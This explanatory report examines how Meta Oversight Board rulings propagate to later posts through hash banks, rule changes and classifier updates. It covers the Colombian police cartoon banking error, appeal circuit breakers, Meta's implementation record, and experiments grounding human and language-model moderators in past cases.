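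A platform could also reduce the harm done while an appeal is pending. The Oversight Board suggested a read-only mode as a penalty short of a ban, in which users keep their accounts but can't post for a set time. Meta could use the same mode during appeals. A wrongly banned user would keep access to messages and photos, and a person who had threatened a journalist could not post another threat. Meta would also need to take down the old threats.

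## What a panel's ruling does to later cases

A ruling can affect later posts even if it comes too late to help the person who appealed. How many posts it affects depends mostly on how the company passes it on. Some rulings affect a single video, while others become a rule that software applies thousands of times before anyone checks it again.

### From one post to many

In September 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on the fake video of a British politician that two users had reported without success. According to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, a majority found that the video broke Meta's hate speech rules because it accused refugees, as a group, of rape. Meta had to remove that video. The Board also recommended heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share harmful deepfakes, but Meta can decline such recommendations.

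After a ruling on a post, Meta has to consider whether it can apply the ruling to identical content in a parallel context. The context matters because a news programme might show a fake video to debunk it. In an earlier case about manipulated audio, the Board asked Meta to put the same warning label on every post that contained the recording. In June 2026, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed this request as one that Meta would carry out in part and had not finished.

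Meta can also put an image in a bank. Software converts the image into a string of data called a hash and looks for matches among new uploads, old posts or both. Depending on the bank, it deletes the matching posts, adds a warning screen or protects them from removal. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes how Meta removed an explicit AI image of an Indian public figure and banked it after the Board took up the case. The woman then did not have to report every copy herself.

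A change to the written rules affects posts that look nothing like the one in the original case. Meta used to remove any post that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other single word. After Meta relaxed the rule on the Oversight Board's advice, the Board counted 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among posts with over 50,000 views. There was no comparison group, so news events may explain part of the rise.

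Finally, a ruling can change the evaluator itself, including which cases it defers. The Board once overturned the automatic removal of a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms and asked Meta to improve its detection of such images. Shiffman, Miller and colleagues report in *Burden of Proof* that over 30 days in 2023, the improved classifier sent 2,500 posts to human review instead of removing them automatically. A new classifier for health content sent another 1,000. But Meta did not disclose how many breast cancer posts it still removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem these 3,500 posts represent.

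### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, showing three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed the post 16 months later. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, and software was removing identical posts.

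The user appealed and lost because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, the one against inciting violence. But of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 (98%) succeeded. The image still stayed in the bank, so the software could go on removing copies while reviewers restored them one at a time. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank and reversed the remaining removals only after the Board selected the case.

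Meta had two safeguards against such a mistake. Two reviewers normally had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, so either both made the same error or the check did not work. The successful appeals also triggered an alert to an engineering team, but a month later nobody had re-examined the image. Meta would not let the Board publish the number of removals. If 5% of the affected users appealed, as in the earlier invented example, there were about 4,300 removals.

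Far fewer than 210 successful appeals would have been enough to expose the error. Suppose that 1% of banked images are there by mistake. Appeals over those images succeed 98% of the time, and appeals over correctly banked images succeed 10% of the time. If the first three appeals over an image all succeed, and the reviewers err independently, the chance that the image is there by mistake is

(0.01 × 0.98³) / (0.01 × 0.98³ + 0.99 × 0.10³) ≈ 90%.

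A successful appeal therefore needs to prompt a review of the rule or bank entry that caused the removal. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker". Once an image has a small number of successful appeals and a reasonable ratio of successes to failures, the breaker pauses enforcement against it until someone reviews it again. Reviewers can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. Meta said in 2023 that it expected more of the teams that run its banks to adopt the feature.

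By the end of 2025, Meta also had a safeguard that does not depend on appeals. It pauses enforcement against a banked image that gets an unusually high number of matches, and the pause becomes permanent if reviewers do not examine the image within a target time. In the cartoon case, by contrast, removals continued after a missed review. The new safeguard is safer for political cartoons, but it could leave violent propaganda up, since that can also produce a sudden burst of matches. Successful appeals are better evidence of a mistake than a high number of matches, though they arrive later.

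Outsiders still cannot check how often banks are wrong. The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for each policy, and Meta refused, arguing that figures for one part of its system would be misleading without context. A mistake could also spread beyond Meta, which shares a database of hashes with other companies, as CDT (2022), a digital rights group, noted in its comment on the case. The cartoon was probably only in Meta's own bank, but a wrong entry in a shared database could lead several platforms to remove the same harmless image.

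### How much Meta carries out

Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by 31 December 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. That figure includes recommendations Meta may study and then reject.

The Board keeps its own tally and asks for proof.

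| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Carried out, with published proof | 60 |
| Partly carried out, with published proof | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined, sometimes after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Left out or reframed by Meta | 26 |

The Board had made 317 recommendations by then, so it had proof of at least partial implementation for about a third. Its headline figure of 74% also includes work in progress and work for which Meta has published no proof. The verified share has risen, though, since December 2023, when Shiffman and colleagues put it at 27%.

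Changes to written rules are the easiest to verify because anyone can read the new text. They made up about half of the recommendations with proof of implementation in 2023, while changes to enforcement made up nearly half of those still in progress. A platform can therefore change its written rules to match a ruling long before its reviewers and software follow it.

A recommendation that Meta marks "complete" may also fall short of what the Board wanted. After examining cross-check, the Board asked Meta to use trends in overturn rates to decide how quickly and how strictly to act on posts awaiting review. Meta gave staff a dashboard that includes past overturn rates and closed the recommendation. Meta's update gives no example of a decision that changed because of those rates.

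Both sets of figures come from organisations with an interest in showing that the arrangement works. Two outside studies look at the Board's rulings, not Meta's compliance. In *Platform Oversight in Practice*, Chala examined 147 decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found that they came from many countries but were concentrated in a few. The other study, by a former member of Meta's content policy team, is relevant to whether the Board is consistent.

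### Does the Board follow its own decisions?

The Board's charter, as quoted by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, makes earlier decisions "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. Such decisions are weaker than binding precedent because the Board can still depart from them. In the cartoon case, the Board cited an earlier ruling on protests in Colombia, in which it had stressed the public interest in criticism of the government. But a panel can cite a decision without following it, and it can usually find some difference between two cases.

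The Cato Institute's *New Report Analyzing Meta’s Oversight Board Finds Mixed Impact Advancing Free Expression* summarises a former Meta employee's study of more than 100 Board cases. The Board left up posts with left-leaning speech 90% of the time and posts with right-leaning speech 41% of the time. In cases that set policy norms, about 60% of rulings expanded expression and 40% restricted it, but the restrictive rulings tended to set broader precedents.

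The gap between 90% and 41% is large enough to need explaining, but it doesn't prove that the Board ignores its precedents. The posts differed in more than their politics, and the Board chose them. In a better test, researchers would match pairs of cases on their facts and the rule involved, without knowing the outcomes, and then count how often the rulings agree. They would need to allow for chance, because if 70% of rulings go one way, two unrelated rulings agree 58% of the time.

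Meta can also change the rules that the precedents interpret. In January 2025 it loosened its hate speech policy, for example by dropping a restriction on calling women "household objects or property". The Board responded with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Decisions made under the old wording may now be a poor guide to what Meta will remove, even if the Board would still reason the same way.

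### Past cases as a guide for people and AI judges

A company can also give reviewers or AI judges the past cases themselves. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023; revised version presented in 2025) compared a three-step method for doing this with giving them written rules.

1. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each as a precedent or as not applicable.
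3. The outcomes of the chosen precedents determine the verdict.

Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 paid participants rated how toxic posts were on a five-point scale. Language models did the same tasks. A model's verdict counted as accurate if it matched the community's or group's recorded decision. The table shows the gain in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points.

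| Group whose decisions were the target | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit, Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit, AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (could be chance) | +10.6 (could be chance) |
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| People who had been targets as well | +19.1 | +20.8 |

These are large gains, but only in consistency with past decisions, which may have been unfair. The past cases also gave people information about local customs that the written rules lacked. That is the point of the method, but it makes the comparison somewhat uneven.

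The gains depended on making precedents binding. After choosing precedents, people also gave their own verdict, which they could base on anything. In the four groups where binding precedents clearly helped, any gain in accuracy from these free verdicts over verdicts based on written rules was within the margin of chance. Showing a panel similar cases without binding it to them may therefore do little for consistency. The exception was AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts beat written rules by 20 points and binding precedents had no clear advantage. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators' tolerance of ambiguous comments contributed to this.

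Posts with similar wording can be very different cases. Suppose a protester posts "death to the dictator", and the closest past case is "death to my neighbour", which moderators removed. A system that retrieves only that case and treats it as binding will remove a political slogan. A system that retrieves 15 cases may also find an earlier protest slogan, but this helps only if whoever selects the precedents can tell the difference.

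Chen and Zhang found that accuracy was unpredictable when the system retrieved only one or three cases. Sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right outcome, so the system could not have chosen correctly. For two groups, accuracy improved little beyond three to five cases, but for the Games community it was still improving at ten. An evaluator that finds no applicable precedent among 15 cases might do well to defer even when it is confident, although the study did not test that rule.

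### When precedents mislead

Boards tend to choose unusual cases, and an unusual case can be a poor basis for a general rule. Suppose a panel restores a museum's photograph of an extremist group's flag, and the company responds by allowing all posts that show the flag. Each month 1,000 posts show it, 50 from museums and historians and 950 from supporters of the group. The new rule corrects 50 wrongful removals and leaves up 950 violations. A rule limited to educational posts would follow the panel's reasoning much better, but the evaluator would have to recognise which posts are educational.

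The Board has sometimes drawn such limits itself. In a 2022 case, it considered a video of a sexual assault in India that a user had shared to raise awareness. It recommended an exception for posts with that purpose, but only if they showed no nudity and specialist reviewers applied the exception. Even a narrow exception can affect many people on a large platform. In three months from December 2024, Meta identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria.

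A ruling can also stay in force after the circumstances that justified it have changed. Suppose that during an election, 900 of every 1,000 posts containing a nickname for a group use it as an insult, so a panel adds it to a list of slurs. Two years later the group has adopted the name with pride, and only 100 of every 1,000 uses are insults. Software that still enforces the ruling would be wrong about 90% of posts containing the nickname. No appeal against the original ruling would have exposed the problem, because the panel was right when it decided.

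Expiry dates would help, but only if someone acts on them. In 2023 the Board told Meta to allow "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei") in the context of protests in Iran until Meta had revised its wider policy. At the end of 2025 Meta was still studying that policy and promised its next update for early 2027. The Board has also asked Meta to audit its list of banned symbols regularly and remove outdated ones. In June 2026 Meta was still assessing whether it could do so.

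The least visible failure comes from retraining an evaluator only on the cases it deferred. Suppose an evaluator handles 10,000 posts.

| | Posts | Evaluator's errors | Posts with a human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided with high confidence | 9,000 | 180 | 0 |
| Deferred | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |

In 150 of the 180 confident errors, the evaluator removed a post because it contained a word that one community uses affectionately. Retraining on the 1,000 human labels might cut the errors on similar deferred posts from 300 to 100, and the company would see that improvement. But none of the 150 posts has a human label, so retraining is unlikely to change how the evaluator treats the word. If the company also trains on the evaluator's own confident verdicts, it reinforces the mistake.

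Random audits can supply the missing labels if the company weights them properly. An audit of 200 of the 9,000 confident verdicts would find about four errors. Each audited post represents 45 posts, so the estimated total is 300 + 4 × 45 = 480 errors, which is the true number. Using the same weights in training would keep the deferred posts from counting for far more than their share. Three or four examples may still be too few to teach the evaluator about the word, but once auditors notice the word, they can search for more posts containing it.

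Meta ran into a form of this problem after a ruling on Indigenous art that its systems had mistaken for hate speech. The Board asked it to measure accuracy on art and other speech that its exceptions protect. Meta had no ready sample to test, because its systems do not label posts that follow the rules. Shiffman and colleagues report that 13 months later Meta instead supplied its overall precision for hate speech (the share of removals that are correct), which it called "consistently very high". Precision can be high even if the system removes most Indigenous art that mentions past atrocities, because such posts are a tiny share of all removals.

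### What precedent saves

Without precedent, panels may treat identical posts differently. In the earlier example, similar panels would remove a contested post 60% of the time. If two users post it and each copy goes to a separate panel, there is a 48% chance that only one copy is removed. Applying the first panel's ruling to both copies treats the two users equally, even if the ruling is wrong.

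Precedent also frees up review capacity, which a company can use to make the first decision more accurate. If reviewers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, assigning a separate reviewer to each of 100 copies of a harmless image takes 100 reviews and leads to about 25 wrongful removals. A panel of five whose majority verdict applies to every copy needs five reviews and is right about 90% of the time, so the expected number of wrongful removals falls to about ten.

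Those ten wrongful removals are an average of two outcomes, a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 100. The more copies there are, the more wrongful removals a single bad ruling can cause, as the police cartoon showed. A circuit breaker makes that risk easier to accept. If 5% of affected users appeal, all of them win, and three wins pause enforcement, the pause comes after about 60 removals on average, even if there are 10,000 copies. Slow appeals would weaken this protection, because the software keeps removing copies while the appeals are pending.

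A written ruling is also easier to challenge than a hash match, because it can give reasons that people can dispute. The Colombian user told the Board that they did not understand why Meta had removed the cartoon, and learning that it matched a hash would not have explained much. In the deepfake case, a minority of the Board thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views and not refugees as a group. Someone whose similar post is removed could use that argument to show that the precedent doesn't fit. Chen and Zhang say that when two reviewers disagree, a record of the precedents each chose also helps to locate the disagreement. Following another of the Board's recommendations, Meta now lets users add context when they appeal a hate speech removal, so they can explain why their post is different.
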